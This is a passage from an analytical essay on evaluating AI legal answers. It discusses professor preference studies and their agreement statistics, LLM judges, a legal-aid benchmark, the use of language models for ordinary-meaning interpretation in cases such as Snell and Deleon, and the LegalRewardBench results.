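Judges who all like the models' answers will often agree, even if they have nothing else in common. The researchers wanted to know whether the professors also shared a professional standard. They took pairs of answers, one from Gemini and one from a professor, that at least two judges had seen. For each pair, they compared the judges' agreement (A) with a minimum (L):

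$$A=1-\frac{2c\,(K-c)}{K(K-1)},\qquad L=\left|1-\frac{2c}{K}\right|$$

Here K is the number of judges who saw the pair, and c is the number who chose Gemini. A is the share of all possible pairings of judges in which both made the same choice. L is the agreement the researchers would expect if the judges shared a liking for the models and otherwise followed their own tastes. Agreement was usually well above L, which the researchers take as evidence of a shared standard.

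A can never be lower than L. If four judges split two against two, two of the six possible pairs agree, so A is 33%, while L is zero. Even a panel that is as divided as possible scores above L, so a score above L cannot show that the judges share a standard.

A fairer comparison is with two judges who each choose Gemini 76% of the time, as these professors did on average, but otherwise choose independently. They would agree on 0.76² + 0.24² = 63.5% of pairs. The next table corrects the professors' agreement for this figure, as kappa does.

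| Kind of question | Observed agreement | Agreement corrected for chance |
|---|---|---|
| Policy | 77% | 0.37 |
| Cases and statutes | 68% | 0.12 |
| Doctrine | 65% | 0.04 |
| Hypothetical disputes | 65% | 0.04 |

The corrected figures are rough, because Gemini's win rate differed slightly between kinds of question and may have differed in the pairs that several judges saw. Even so, the professors seem to have had something like a common standard for policy questions and hardly any for hypothetical disputes, which the researchers call a paradigmatic test of legal judgement. The researchers also report that a rescaled correlation between judges supports their conclusion. Asking the professors to choose between two colleagues' answers would have been a cleaner test, because a general liking for the models could not have inflated their agreement.

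### Adding more models

The professors had time to compare only two models, so the researchers used an LLM judge, Llama-4 Maverick, to compare others. They first tested it on 754 pairs of answers that the professors had judged. For each professor in turn, they took the majority choice of the other professors. Maverick matched this majority about as often as the professor who matched it most.

Maverick then judged 42,652 comparisons. It ranked Claude Opus 4.7 first, followed by ChatGPT 5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and ranked the professors below every model. NotebookLM and a commercial tutoring product ranked well below Gemini 2.5 Pro, although both were built on it and had access to the casebook.

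The test on 754 pairs supports the professors' low ranking better than it supports the order of the models. Professors usually preferred a model's answer to a colleague's, so a judge that always picked the model's answer would match the majority on most such pairs without assessing the law. No professor had compared Claude with ChatGPT. The researchers are less confident in the precise order of closely ranked systems than in the general pattern.

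### From office hours to legal advice

The headline of Stanford Law School's *AI Outperforms Law Professors in Stanford Law Study* is broader than the experiment, which measured the answers professors would give to a student. The researchers limit their claim to short answers like those given in office hours, and they say they have not shown that students learn more.

Professors are well placed to judge a tutoring model's answers because they know the doctrine and have authority over the course, since they set and grade the examination. The researchers suggest that a law school could train a tutoring model on its own teachers' choices, using a method similar to RLHF or DPO.

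Advising a client is different from teaching a student. A professor wants a student who asks about the Alcatraz race to learn why the person who made the offer generally cannot withdraw it after the swimmers have started. A lawyer whose client won the race would ask whether anyone recorded the promise, whether the person who made it has $10,000, and what it would cost to sue. The answer that best explains the doctrine could therefore be less useful to the winner than one that addresses these questions. A developer who trains a model for clients on the professors' choices assumes that practitioners would choose the same way, which the study did not test.

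The professors also wrote the losing answers. They had about three minutes and no client who would suffer from a mistake, and they generally did no research. The researchers defend these conditions as realistic for office hours. The results barely changed when they removed every comparison involving the 14 answers (out of 153) whose author did not teach the subject or had looked something up. Unfamiliar questions are therefore unlikely to explain the models' lead, but this check does not show how the professors would have done with more time and access to legal sources.

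An earlier study by Vals AI, a company that tests AI systems, gave human lawyers better conditions. According to Legaltech Hub's *Vals AI Releases Benchmarking Report Assessing Capabilities of Top Legal GenAI Platforms*, law firms set the questions, and the lawyers who answered them had two weeks and did not know they were in a study. An automated system then marked the answers against a list of required elements. This design gives a fairer picture of what lawyers can produce, but some tasks involved hundreds of pages, which would be impractical for most preference data.

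The professors' independence is also open to question. The paper has sixteen authors from outside Stanford, at fourteen law schools, and the participants were also sixteen professors at fourteen law schools, so the professors who judged the answers appear to be co-authors of the study. They include the casebook's three authors, which suggests they know the subject well. But a co-author may prefer a striking result. Hiding the source of each answer protects against this only if the judges could not recognise a model's writing, and the paper does not report a test of whether they could. The instructions did warn the judges that praise for a student's question did not show that a model wrote the answer, because many professors had begun their answers that way too.

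### A preferred answer may still be wrong

The researchers deliberately did not check whether the answers the professors preferred were correct. They argue that much of legal teaching has no single right answer, so quality depends on a standard that professors share but have not written down. They also argue that many earlier evaluations were less favourable to AI in law because those studies mostly measured accuracy against a fixed answer and tested older kinds of model.

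The argument is reasonable for the policy questions. However, the professors who submitted the questions had labelled 24 of the 40 as having a clear answer. In one, a car dealer imports a sports car for a buyer who agrees to pay $35,000 and then backs out. The dealer spends $500 listing the car and sells it at auction for $30,000. The usual formula for a seller's damages gives $5,500, which is the $5,000 shortfall plus the listing fee. An answer with a different figure is probably wrong, even if many professors would give it to a student. Checking such answers for correctness would have shown how often the professors preferred an incorrect one.

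The judges had little time to notice errors. In the researchers' own trials, each choice took an average of about 45 seconds, roughly the time it takes to read two answers of 90 words each. The judges saw all the pairs for one question in a row, so they had often read one of the answers already, but they could hardly have looked anything up.

The harm flags are also a kind of preference. A professor could flag an answer because it misstated the law or because it would confuse a beginner, and the flag rates do not separate the two reasons. If most of the flags on colleagues' answers were for legal errors, then contracts professors make a fair number of mistakes when they write quickly and from memory. The same professors also judged quickly and from memory, so they may have missed similar mistakes in a model's fluent answers.

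This does not show that professors are poor judges in general. People can often recognise a better answer than they could write, which was the original reason for training on comparisons. With more time and access to sources, the same sixteen people could provide much better evidence about which answers are correct.

### What people without legal training prefer

Clients usually have to decide whether to act on an answer they cannot check. In *Objection Overruled!*, Schneiders, Hyde and colleagues (2024) studied this decision with people in the United Kingdom recruited online. Participants read about problems in traffic, planning and property law, each with advice from a lawyer or a language model, and rated on a nine-point scale how willing they would be to act on the advice.

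The first experiment had 100 participants, and the researchers told half of them who had written each piece of advice. The half who were not told were significantly more willing to act on the model's advice than on the lawyer's. A second experiment, with 78 people who did not know the source, gave the same result. In a third, 110 people tried to guess the source and did better than chance. The people who preferred the model's advice in the earlier experiments may therefore have sensed that a machine wrote it.

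In one of the problems, a neighbour has failed several times to get planning permission to replace a house, and a builder has now arrived with a large digger. The lawyer's advice begins with section 57 of the Town and Country Planning Act 1990, under which development, including demolition, needs permission. The model's advice begins with section 196, which it describes as a ban on unauthorised demolition in conservation areas, although the question does not mention a conservation area. Someone who knows planning law would ask about this at once, but to most readers the two openings look equally authoritative.

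The models in these experiments are now outdated, so the results don't show how clients would judge current ones. The results are also weaker evidence about clients than they seem, because the participants were paid £9 an hour to rate advice on other people's problems and had neither legal knowledge nor a stake in the outcome. Someone with a digger working outside her home might have read the advice more sceptically or phoned the council.

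The participants' preference for the model does not prove that they were fooled, since the contracts professors preferred models too. Neither study checked whether the preferred advice was legally better. Schneiders and colleagues treat their result mainly as a warning about trust. They cite a survey in which 45% of people said they were likely to use language models for legal advice in future, so many people without legal training will be making this judgement alone.

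Real clients can report what happened after they received the advice, which professors and survey participants cannot. The bakery's owner, for example, eventually learns whether the mill accepted her offer. Such reports arrive months later, and the outcomes depend partly on luck, so a developer could not use them as the only labels. Still, they might reveal advice that looked good to every expert but did not work.

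### Who sets the standard for civil legal help?

Many people with a civil legal problem never reach a lawyer. A 2022 study by the Legal Services Corporation, which funds legal aid in the United States, found that low-income Americans got no help or not enough help with 92% of their substantial civil legal problems. In November 2026, Vals AI and NextLadder Ventures published an evaluation of 23 AI systems as a first point of contact for people in this position. The details of the evaluation given here come from EconoTimes' news report *AI Legal Benchmark Finds Local Referrals Lag Behind Legal Explanations*.

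Legal-aid experts helped develop 504 scenarios under the laws of six US states, and the published evaluation used half of them. GPT-5 played the person seeking help. The systems could search the web and ask follow-up questions, and an automated evaluator scored each conversation against rubrics. EconoTimes reports that experts wrote the rubrics, but it does not name the experts or say whether anyone else checked their criteria, so it is hard to know how far to trust the scores.

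The systems met 78% to 87% of the criteria for explaining legal concepts, but only 30% to 50% of those for identifying a specific service, such as a local legal-aid group or a court's self-help centre. For 21 of the 23 systems, at least 70% of final responses mentioned a national directory. Vals AI's experts considered a directory less useful than a local referral, because the reader may still have to work out which listed programme covers her area.

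A contracts professor who read these conversations would probably have approved of the explanations and might not have noticed the missing referral. Knowing which office takes eviction cases in a particular county is also legal expertise, and legal aid workers are the most likely to have it.

Vals AI required a system to meet 80% of the criteria to count as a dependable first contact. None did, although Qwen 3.8 Max came close with 76.37%. Experts can judge which criteria an answer meets, but setting the threshold also means deciding how much error is acceptable when the alternative may be no help at all. The people who need the help have an interest in that decision. GPT-5 played those people in the scored conversations, so nobody in them had a stake in the outcome, and the benchmark does not measure whether anyone found a lawyer or resolved a dispute.

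### Dividing the work

If no single kind of judge qualifies on all four grounds, a developer could give each kind the part of the work it is suited to. Konya and colleagues did this for their mental health chatbot when they had the public set the goals and experts write the rules.

For commercial contracts, small-business owners might agree on three aims: keep the business running, know the likely cost before starting a dispute, and never miss a deadline. Contract lawyers would turn these into rules, such as "give the likely notice period, with its source" and "estimate the cost of a claim before recommending one". Other lawyers would check the law in each answer, and the developer would correct the rules whenever a court ruling contradicted them. The rules could serve as a rubric for making preference pairs.

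Under these rules, neither answer to the bakery's owner is adequate. Answer A explains her claim but not its cost, and answer B doesn't mention that she has one. A single vote for A or B would not have recorded either fault.

The main advantage of this arrangement is that it separates different kinds of failure. If an answer follows every rule but the owners find it useless, the rules do not serve the aims. If the checking lawyers find that an answer misstates the notice period, the answer is legally wrong even if the owners like it.

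One objection is that people cannot set sensible aims without knowing some law. An owner who has never heard of reasonable notice will not list compensation among her aims, because she assumes the mill may leave at any time. Lawyers could explain the options before the owners choose, but the explanation will influence their choice. If it opens with the cost of litigation, fewer owners will want to enforce their rights.

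The experts also have to make judgments that go beyond law. A rule that the model must estimate costs before recommending a claim will discourage some good lawsuits as well as some hopeless ones, and lawyers who worry about liability may write too many warnings into the rules. The developer could show the owners sample answers written under different rules and let them choose the balance, but the owners may choose the more fluent sample, which was the original problem.

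Conflict between users is a greater problem in law than in mental health. Almost everyone wants a person in a crisis to survive, but the mill wants to end the contract cheaply and the bakery wants as much as it can get. Konya and colleagues look for goals with broad support across groups. Mills and bakeries might both support "state the notice period accurately", but mills would not support "help the customer get the best possible settlement", although a lawyer acting for the bakery is supposed to do that. A developer could let the public set only the aims that all users share, and ask each user for her other aims when she asks her question.

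Some aims should not be open to a vote. Many people in debt might like advice on hiding property from their creditors, but a lawyer may not help them do it. Courts, legislatures and professional regulators have already set such limits, so the lawyers who write the rules would need the power to refuse an aim. They would also need to be required to give the legal reason, because otherwise they could reject aims they merely consider unwise.

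Konya and colleagues worked on mental health, so the case for using their method in law rests on analogy. A developer could test the method by training one copy of a model on lawyers' overall preferences and another through the divided process. New clients would then say which copy's answers helped them more, and lawyers not involved in the training would check both sets of answers for errors without knowing which copy wrote each one.

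## When the law asks what ordinary people mean, who should judge?

When Justice Holmes held in 1931 that an aeroplane was not a "motor vehicle", he relied on what the statute's words would make most people picture, without surveying anyone. American judges still often interpret statutes and contracts by their ordinary meaning, the meaning ordinary speakers would give the words. The usual justification is that people without legal training have to understand and follow rules every day.

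Under this test, legal training no longer qualifies someone to judge. If a town wants to know whether people think of an electric scooter as a "vehicle", twelve practising lawyers are the wrong people to ask, because they may have a traffic code's definition in mind. A model trained on their preferences could learn the lawyers' sense of the word instead of the public's. For this reason, *Prompting from the bench* (Purushothama, Min and colleagues, 2025) tested general language models on ordinary meaning and left out specialised legal ones. It also quotes Chief Justice John Roberts, who suggested at a Supreme Court hearing that the most useful method would probably be a poll of 100 ordinary speakers.

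### Judge Newsom and the trampoline

In *Generative Interpretation* (2024), the law professors Yonathan Arbel and David Hoffman argued that language models could help courts read contracts. They thought the method only had to be harder to misuse than the alternatives, not perfect. Judges who use dictionaries, for example, already have some freedom to choose whichever one suits them.

Judge Kevin Newsom discussed the idea in *Snell v. United Specialty Insurance Company*, which the Eleventh Circuit, a federal appeals court, decided in May 2024. James Snell, a landscaper in Alabama, had sunk a trampoline into a client's backyard. A girl fell off it and hit her face on the wooden board around the edge, and her father sued. Snell's insurance covered injuries arising from "landscaping".

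Newsom spent hours on the word "landscaping." If it had to involve plants or other natural features, it would exclude walkways and accent lights. If it had to improve a garden's appearance, it would exclude regrading a yard to keep water out of the basement, which Newsom had once done and considered landscaping. The photographs of Snell's work did not look like landscaping to him, but he could not explain why.

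A clerk then asked ChatGPT for the ordinary meaning of "landscaping". ChatGPT defined it as altering the visible features of land for aesthetic or practical purposes. When asked whether installing an in-ground trampoline was landscaping, it answered yes. Google's Bard replied that this depended on how broadly one defined the word and that there was no right or wrong answer.

None of this affected the outcome. The court ruled for the insurer because Alabama law treats an insurance application as part of the policy, and Snell had answered "no" when the form asked whether he did any construction of recreational or playground equipment. Ordinary speakers could have explained how they use "landscaping", but finding the rule that made the question unnecessary required a lawyer.

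Newsom agreed with the Eleventh Circuit's ruling and wrote separately to explain why judges should consider using language models. His main reason is that they learn from an enormous amount of everyday language. GPT-3.5 Turbo, for example, trained on more than 400 billion words, from novels to comment threads. He adds that models can use context to tell a baseball bat from the animal, that they cost little or nothing, and that a judge can publish every question and answer. By contrast, judges seldom explain why they picked one dictionary definition over another.

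He also acknowledges that models invent facts, that lawyers could try different models or wordings until they got the answer they wanted, and that people who write little online have little influence on the training data. When he asked ChatGPT about "toboggan", it mentioned only the sled, though his dictionary also lists a stocking cap, a sense used mainly in the American South and Midland.

The main reason depends on an assumption about how a model defines a word. A model is trained on millions of sentences about gardens, but also on dictionaries, textbooks and forum arguments about words. Purushothama and colleagues think that a model asked what a word means probably draws more on what people say about language than on how they use it. If so, ChatGPT's definition of landscaping may be based in good part on the kind of dictionary entries that Newsom found inadequate.

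### Thirty answers about "physically restrained"

Newsom returned to the subject in *United States v. Deleon*, which the Eleventh Circuit (2024) decided that September. The sentencing guidelines prescribe a longer sentence for a robber who "physically restrained" a victim, and the issue was whether threatening someone with a gun is enough. The court had held in earlier cases that it was. Newsom accepted that those decisions bound him but thought the court had misread the phrase.

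He knew of no reputable dictionary that defined the whole phrase, so he asked ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini ten times each for its ordinary meaning. He used the free versions at the time, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Flash, which are all long outdated. The 30 answers differed in length and examples but shared what he called a common core, the use of tangible force through bodily contact or some device. The variation worried him at first, but he then reasoned that the ideal test would be to ask every living speaker of American English, and that their answers would vary in much the same way.

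The comparison is misleading, because repeated answers from one model are not answers from different people. They vary because the program picks each token at random according to the model's probabilities. A setting called temperature controls how much they vary. If a model gives "yes" a probability of p and "no" the rest, then at temperature T it answers "yes" with probability

$$p_T=\frac{p^{1/T}}{p^{1/T}+(1-p)^{1/T}}$$

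Suppose a model's answer is "yes" 70% of the time at a temperature of 1. Lowering the temperature to 0.5 raises that to 84%, and raising it to 2 reduces it to 60%, even though people still use the phrase the same way. Newsom knew about the setting but could not adjust it in the free versions, so the consistency of his 30 answers depended partly on settings chosen by three companies.

Newsom came to think that judges should ask a model for a word's general definition, as they would with a dictionary, and should not ask it to apply the word to the facts. This keeps the decision with the judge, but the definition may not settle the dispute. Several of Claude's answers gave blocking a person's path as an example of physical restraint, and a robber who stands in a doorway with a gun blocks people's path without touching anyone.

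By the end of *Deleon*, Newsom thought AI might serve "a valuable auxiliary role" in interpretation, but he did not think it could make interpretation scientific or replace dictionaries. *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* (2026) describes a similar use by Judge Joshua Deahl of the District of Columbia's appeals court. In an animal cruelty case, he used a model to test whether it was common knowledge that leaving a dog in a car for over an hour on a 98-degree day would harm it.

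### 138 insurance claims and 15 models

Testing whether models understand words as ordinary people do requires asking ordinary people. Brandon Waldon and colleagues did this in 2023 using 138 hypothetical claims based on real insurance contracts. In one, Steve's policy covers car accessories "while in or on the car", and an accident damages his navigation system. The participants were 1,338 native English speakers in the United States, recruited online (the later paper also gives the number as 1,346). About 30 people judged whether each claim was covered, answering "yes", "no" or "can't decide". For 84 of the 138 claims, the majority answered "yes".

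Purushothama and colleagues put the same claims to GPT-4 and 14 open models from the Llama 3, OLMo 2, Mistral, Gemma and GPT-2 families. The open models had up to 70 billion parameters, and all 15 are now old. Some had only initial training on text, while others were instruction-tuned, meaning developers had also trained them to respond to requests. The researchers compared the probabilities each model gave to "yes" and "no" as the first word of its answer.

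When the researchers asked a plain yes-or-no question, six of the models each gave the same verdict on at least 127 of the 138 claims, and three of those did so on all 138. The researchers compare such models to stopped clocks, because their answers are sometimes right but do not depend on the claim.

For the other models, the researchers wanted to know whether a stronger "yes" went with a larger share of people saying yes. They calculated

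$$\Delta=P(\text{covered})-P(\text{not covered})$$

for each claim and fitted a straight line between Δ and the share of participants who thought the claim was covered. For a model that reflected public opinion exactly, the share would be 0.5 + 0.5Δ. The measure of fit was R², the proportion of the variation in people's answers that the line explains.

GPT-4 had an R² of 0.60 and the instruction-tuned Llama with 70 billion parameters had 0.52, while no other model exceeded 0.27. These results are for the wording that worked best for each model. With a different wording, the correlation for the large Llama model was negative.

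GPT-4's answers were also much more one-sided than people's. The slope and threshold that the researchers report give a best-fitting line of roughly 0.565 + 0.26Δ. This line predicts that about 82% of people would say a policy covered a claim when GPT-4 was certain that it did, and about 30% would still say so when GPT-4 was certain that it did not. A court that saw only GPT-4's answer would not learn of this disagreement.

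When the researchers used a cut-off to turn GPT-4's probabilities into verdicts, it matched the majority of participants on 83% of claims, compared with 61% for always answering "covered". The 83% overstates GPT-4's accuracy, because the researchers chose the cut-off using the participants' answers. They argue that a tool that is wrong on one claim in six is unsuitable for courts.

The human figures are uncertain too. If 60% of the public thinks a policy covers a claim, a random sample of 30 people will have a majority who think it doesn't about 10% of the time. Some of GPT-4's apparent errors may therefore come from sampling error in the human figures, and no model could have reached an R² of 1.

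The researchers' main example of a clear error is also less clear than it looks. Belinda's home insurance covers "escape of water" from an internal source. She fills her bath with paint to dip her sculptures in, and the bath cracks and leaks. Only 17% of participants thought the policy covered the damage, but GPT-4 strongly favoured coverage, with a Δ of 0.85. However, the researchers had added an instruction to consider how ordinary speakers would understand "internal source", and a bath is an internal source. People may have rejected the claim because paint is not water, while GPT-4 may have given a sensible answer to the narrower question of whether the source was internal.

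### One claim in nine wordings

The researchers asked about every claim in nine ways that should all produce the same verdict. The next table applies them to a simplified version of Snell's case, in which the policyholder is called John. The last column shows the verdict of an imaginary model that ignores the claim and always picks "yes", or option A.

| Question | Meaning of "yes" or A | Verdict |
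|---|---|---|
| Is John covered, yes or no? | Covered | Covered |
| Is John covered, no or yes? | Covered | Covered |
| Is John not covered? | Not covered | Not covered |
| Do you agree that John is covered? | Covered | Covered |
| Do you agree that John is not covered? | Not covered | Not covered |
| Do you disagree that John is covered? | Not covered | Not covered |
| Do you disagree that John is not covered? | Covered | Covered |
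| A: John is covered. B: John is not covered. | Covered | Covered |
| A: John is not covered. B: John is covered. | Not covered | Not covered |

The imaginary model splits five to four on every claim. The smallest instruction-tuned Llama model, with 1 billion parameters, split five to four on 129 of the 138. The large Llama models handled the claims better, but their answers still depended heavily on the wording. When the question changed from "do you agree that John is covered" to "do you agree that John is not covered", the share of claims that the instruction-tuned version classified as covered changed by 46 percentage points, a net change of about 63 verdicts.

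The models gave the same verdict for all nine wordings in only nine of the 2,070 combinations of model and claim (15 models and 138 claims). GPT-4, the best model, did so on only five claims, but it gave the same verdict for at least seven wordings on 125 of the 138. Some of the wordings are also hard for people to answer. Few judges would ask a chatbot whether it disagrees that John is not covered, and anyone who answered that question quickly might get it wrong. The participants had answered a plain question about coverage, so the experiment doesn't show how much rewording would have changed their answers.

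Removing the four wordings that most often went against a model's usual verdict helped, but the models were still unanimous on only 33% of claims. A lawyer could exploit this by trying several reasonable questions and showing the court only the most favourable answer. Newsom proposes that users report all the wordings they tried and the range of answers. This would expose the instability if everyone complied, but the other side cannot easily discover a question that a lawyer tried and left out.

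### Tests by critics and defenders

In *Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models Are Unreliable Judges* (2025), Jonathan Choi tested five contract disputes from Arbel and Hoffman's *Generative Interpretation*. Arbel and Hoffman had tried 20 paraphrases, while Choi had Claude 3.5 write 2,000 of each dispute and compared the probabilities that models assigned to the two possible answers. According to Purushothama and colleagues, he found that the results varied considerably with the wording, across models, training methods and ways of reading the output. Some paraphrases changed the wording substantially, so part of the variation could be a reasonable response to a different question.

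In *Large Language Models for Legal Interpretation? Don't Take Their Word for It* (2026), Waldon and another group of colleagues made subtle changes to Newsom's questions about landscaping and physical restraint until the models gave the opposite judgement. These two examples show that someone with an interest in the result could do this on purpose, but not how often it happens by accident.

Eric Martínez is more optimistic. For *Traditional and Computational Canons* (2025), he asked judges, lawyers, laypeople and models questions from decided American cases. GPT-4 gave the same answer as most laypeople on 78% of the questions, and on 83% of those with a clear lay majority. According to Purushothama and colleagues, he concluded that models can match the lay consensus at least as often as courts do.

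Martínez's comparison with courts matters because a judge who refuses to use a model still has to estimate ordinary meaning. If the judge's intuition is wrong one time in four, a model that is wrong one time in six would be an improvement. But the model's answers are useful only if the judge can tell when to rely on them, and a persuasive wrong answer could mislead a judge whose intuition was sound.

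The most recent retest that Purushothama and colleagues describe is by Dawson Petersen and two of the original researchers (2026). They collected new human judgements on similar material and tested GPT-5 with and without its reasoning mode, in which the model works through a problem before answering. With reasoning, GPT-5 was fairly robust to changes in wording, but its answers still did not correlate well with people's. GPT-5 is no longer the latest model either, but the result suggests that consistency and agreement with ordinary speakers are separate problems, because a model can give the same unusual reading every time.

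Arbel and Hoffman (2026), in *Generative Gap Filling*, answer a different objection, that nobody can check an interpretation because legal meaning has no accessible ground truth. They removed a negotiated term from real contracts, described an event the term would have governed, and asked readers to predict what the parties had agreed. Laypeople were right about half the time, twice the rate expected by chance. Experienced lawyers were right 59% of the time and models 88%. The models were nearly perfect on commercially normal terms but right only about 60% of the time when the parties had chosen unusual terms.

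This is good evidence that models can predict what contracting parties wrote, but it does not measure ordinary meaning. The reference answer came from the people who negotiated the deal, probably with lawyers, and knowledge of commercial practice helped readers find it. That knowledge could mislead someone trying to predict how the public reads a word in a home insurance policy.

### Closer to ordinary speakers or to the annotators?

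Purushothama and colleagues compared models before and after instruction tuning, which developers often combine with preference training, so the study did not isolate the effect of preference training. The next table shows how many of the 138 claims each model classified as covered when asked the plain question, and its R² with the wording that worked best for it.

| Model | Claims covered, before tuning | After tuning | Best R², before tuning | After tuning |
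|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3, 70 billion parameters | 28 | 59 | 0.25 | 0.52 |
| Llama 3, 8 billion | 80 | 0 | 0.04 | 0.20 |
| Llama 3, 3 billion | 127 | 53 | 0.03 | 0.06 |
| Llama 3, 1 billion | 138 | 138 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| OLMo 2, 7 billion | 70 | 53 | 0.07 | 0.18 |
| Gemma, 7 billion | 39 | 131 | 0.10 | 0.06 |

The human majority considered 84 claims covered. Tuning improved the correlation for four of the six models, most of all for the largest, but it raised the number of claims classified as covered for some models and lowered it for others. The Llama model with 8 billion parameters classified 80 claims as covered before tuning, close to the human figure, and none afterwards. Yet its probabilities matched people's opinions better after tuning, which a developer could not have seen from the verdicts alone.

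InstructGPT, the early model trained on contractors' rankings, provides more direct but weaker evidence about preference training. When Waldon and colleagues tested it on the same claims in 2023, it predicted more consensus among people than there was. Giving it a few examples in the prompt reduced the problem. They did not isolate preference training either, but one would expect RLHF to produce overstated consensus, because it can turn a narrow split among annotators into near-certainty.

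Recruiting ordinary speakers as annotators would replace the lawyers' sense of a word with the public's, but training could still erase the minority's reading. Annotators who compare two chatbot answers also judge more than the meaning of a word. Someone who would never call a trampoline landscaping might still prefer an answer that does, because its explanation is clearer. Training on that preference would then teach the model a reading that the annotator rejects.

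A developer who wants a model to reflect public usage could ask people about the word itself and train the model to predict how they divide. If a share q of people say "yes" and the model predicts a share p, a suitable loss is

$$\mathcal{L}=-\big[q\log p+(1-q)\log(1-p)\big]$$

The loss is smallest when p equals q. With 60% of people saying "yes", a prediction of 0.6 has a loss of 0.67, while a near-certain 0.98 has a loss of 1.58. Unlike ordinary preference training, this rewards the model for reporting that 40% of people disagree. Developers would still need to test separately whether the model works on words and disputes that were not in the survey.

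### What a survey leaves to the court

Newsom called surveys "wildly impractical" because judges and lawyers lack the time and money to poll the public in every case. This objection is weak for training data. Thirty judgements on each of 138 claims make 4,140 judgements. At two minutes each, they would take 138 hours and cost about £1,240, before recruitment fees, at the £9 an hour that Schneiders and colleagues paid participants. The same hours would cost $138,000 at the top rate assumed for lawyers in *JudgmentBench*.

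Lack of context is a more serious problem. Participants usually read a few sentences, while a court has the whole contract and the parties' arguments. A participant could say whether installing a trampoline is landscaping without learning what Snell had written on his application. Researchers could show participants the full policy, but many would skim it, as many policyholders do.

The answer also depends on whom the researchers ask. Even a random poll of 100 people has a margin of error of about ten percentage points, so a result of 55 to 45 doesn't reliably show which view most people hold. An online panel is not a random sample, and a panel of native speakers excludes many people whom the law binds. People in Alabama and Oregon could answer a survey about toboggans differently, and a national average might describe neither group.

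Courts generally give words the meaning they had when the text was adopted, and a survey today cannot show what "motor vehicle" meant in 1919. Language models do not easily avoid this problem either. Newsom hoped engineers would find a way to limit a question to a particular period.

Survey results can still correct judges who rely too much on their own intuition or a dictionary. Newsom cites Kevin Tobia's *Testing Ordinary Meaning* (2020) as survey research showing that dictionaries do not always capture how ordinary people understand legal texts. A judge could accept that finding and still deny that the majority's reading should decide the case.

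The legal test may be how a reasonable reader would understand a text, rather than an average one. If 70% of survey participants overlook an exception in the next sentence, a court should not overlook it too. Researchers could ask comprehension questions and exclude people who fail them. But each exclusion makes the sample less ordinary, and someone has to decide how careful a reasonable reader is. A judge can also present her own opinion as the reasonable reader's, which a survey should help prevent.

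A court also has to decide what a divided result means. In *Snell*, the court was willing to assume that "landscaping" was ambiguous and to read the word in the policyholder's favour, as courts commonly do with unclear insurance terms. Under that rule, an insurer may have to pay even if most people share its reading. If 60% of people think that a policy excludes a claim and 40% think that it covers it, the 40% may be enough to show that the policy is ambiguous.

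## Can a language model replace the expert judge?

Expert judges are slow and expensive. Fan and colleagues report spending about $100 on GPT-4o to grade the answers of every model they tested on Swiss law exams, whereas each of their three legal experts needed about ten hours to grade 50 answers. Because the savings are so large, developers will use LLM judges if they grade well enough. LegalRewardBench is the most detailed test of how well they judge legal answers.

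### The design of LegalRewardBench

Huang and colleagues published LegalRewardBench in October 2026 to measure how often a model picks the better of two legal answers. Its 1,331 preference pairs cover 41 kinds of task in Chinese law. The researchers sorted the tasks into five levels, from recalling a rule to drafting a document.

The chosen questions had a reference answer and fairly clear criteria. About 30 models, with between 3 billion and a trillion parameters, answered them. Annotators used the reference answers to write the rubrics. Fixed rules scored the answers in the 182 pairs that involved reciting statutes or predicting prison terms, and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored the answers in the rest.

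The better answer in each pair had to score at least 10% higher than the other and be in the top half. One of the five law students then checked each pair, and the researchers kept it only if the student agreed with the automatic scores.

The table gives the results for Claude Opus 4.7, the most accurate model tested. Anthropic has since replaced it. The agreement column shows how often two annotators made the same choice when the researchers rechecked a sample.

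| Level | Example of a task | Pairs | Annotators' agreement | Opus 4.7 | Opus 4.7 with reference answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | Recite an article of a statute | 306 | 76.2% | 91.8% | 94.9% |
| Understanding | Extract a timeline from a case | 228 | 70.0% | 81.4% | 90.1% |
| Analysis | Identify the disputed issues | 377 | 64.7% | 87.0% | 89.0% |
| Decision | Predict a prison term | 296 | 76.2% | 87.5% | 96.1% |
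| Writing | Draft an indictment | 124 | 96.2% | 82.7% | 85.5% |
| All | | 1,331 | 79.2% | 86.9% | 91.8% |

General models did better than models trained specifically to judge, the best of which reached about 78%. Legal training did not help much either. LegalOne-8B, a model specialised in law, scored 74.7%, slightly less than Qwen3-8B, a general model of the same size.

### Reference answers and model-written rubrics

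Huang and colleagues gave five models the reference answer, and the overall accuracy of all five improved. GPT-5.2's rose from 80.5% to 88.7%. On writing tasks, however, Kimi K2.5's accuracy fell five points and GPT-4o's fell three. A reference indictment is only one of many acceptable ones, and these two models may have penalised drafts for departing from it.

Part of the gain comes from how the researchers made the labels. The annotators used the reference answers to write the rubrics, and the rubrics largely determined which answer won. A model that is given the reference answer therefore has much of the basis for the label. Providing the reference answer is legitimate when it is correct, but the higher score doesn't show that the model has more legal knowledge.

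The researchers also had the five models write a brief rubric for each question before comparing the answers. Accuracy changed by less than 1.5 points for four of them but fell from 80.7% to 71.8% for Kimi K2.5. Huang and colleagues suggest that models write generic rubrics about clarity and completeness, which miss the specific legal issues. For the welding fine, a generic rubric might reward an answer for explaining the surcharge, while the annotators' rubric requires the rate of 3% a day, which a model without that information cannot put in a rubric.

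Reasoning before the verdict made little difference. It helped four of five models, but by less than two points, and made Qwen3-8B slightly worse.

### Training a model to judge

Huang and colleagues next tried to train better legal judges from two small general models, using the 39,000 pairs that GPT-5.2 had scored against reference answers. They trained one version of each model with the Bradley–Terry formula to output a numerical score. They trained another with GRPO to write out a verdict, and rewarded it when the verdict matched the label.

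| Method | Qwen3-8B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt only | 75.7% | 65.8% |
| Prompt with reference answer | 82.3% | 71.1% |
| Trained to output a score | 73.0% | 72.6% |
| Trained to write a verdict | 79.0% | 70.8% |

Training Qwen3-8B to output a score made it worse, and training it to write a verdict helped less than showing it the reference answer. The researchers conclude that developers should generally prompt a strong general model instead of training a specialised one.

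The results for Qwen2.5-7B are less one-sided. Both kinds of training improved it by at least five points, and the version that outputs a score did slightly better than the untrained model with a reference answer. A trained judge can also be used on questions that have no reference answer.

The training pairs may have been too easy. For each training question, the researchers paired the best of six answers with the worst, but they had tried to keep trivial comparisons out of the benchmark. A model can learn to separate an excellent answer from a terrible one without learning to notice a missing exception. The paper does not test this explanation.

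### Picking the best of four answers

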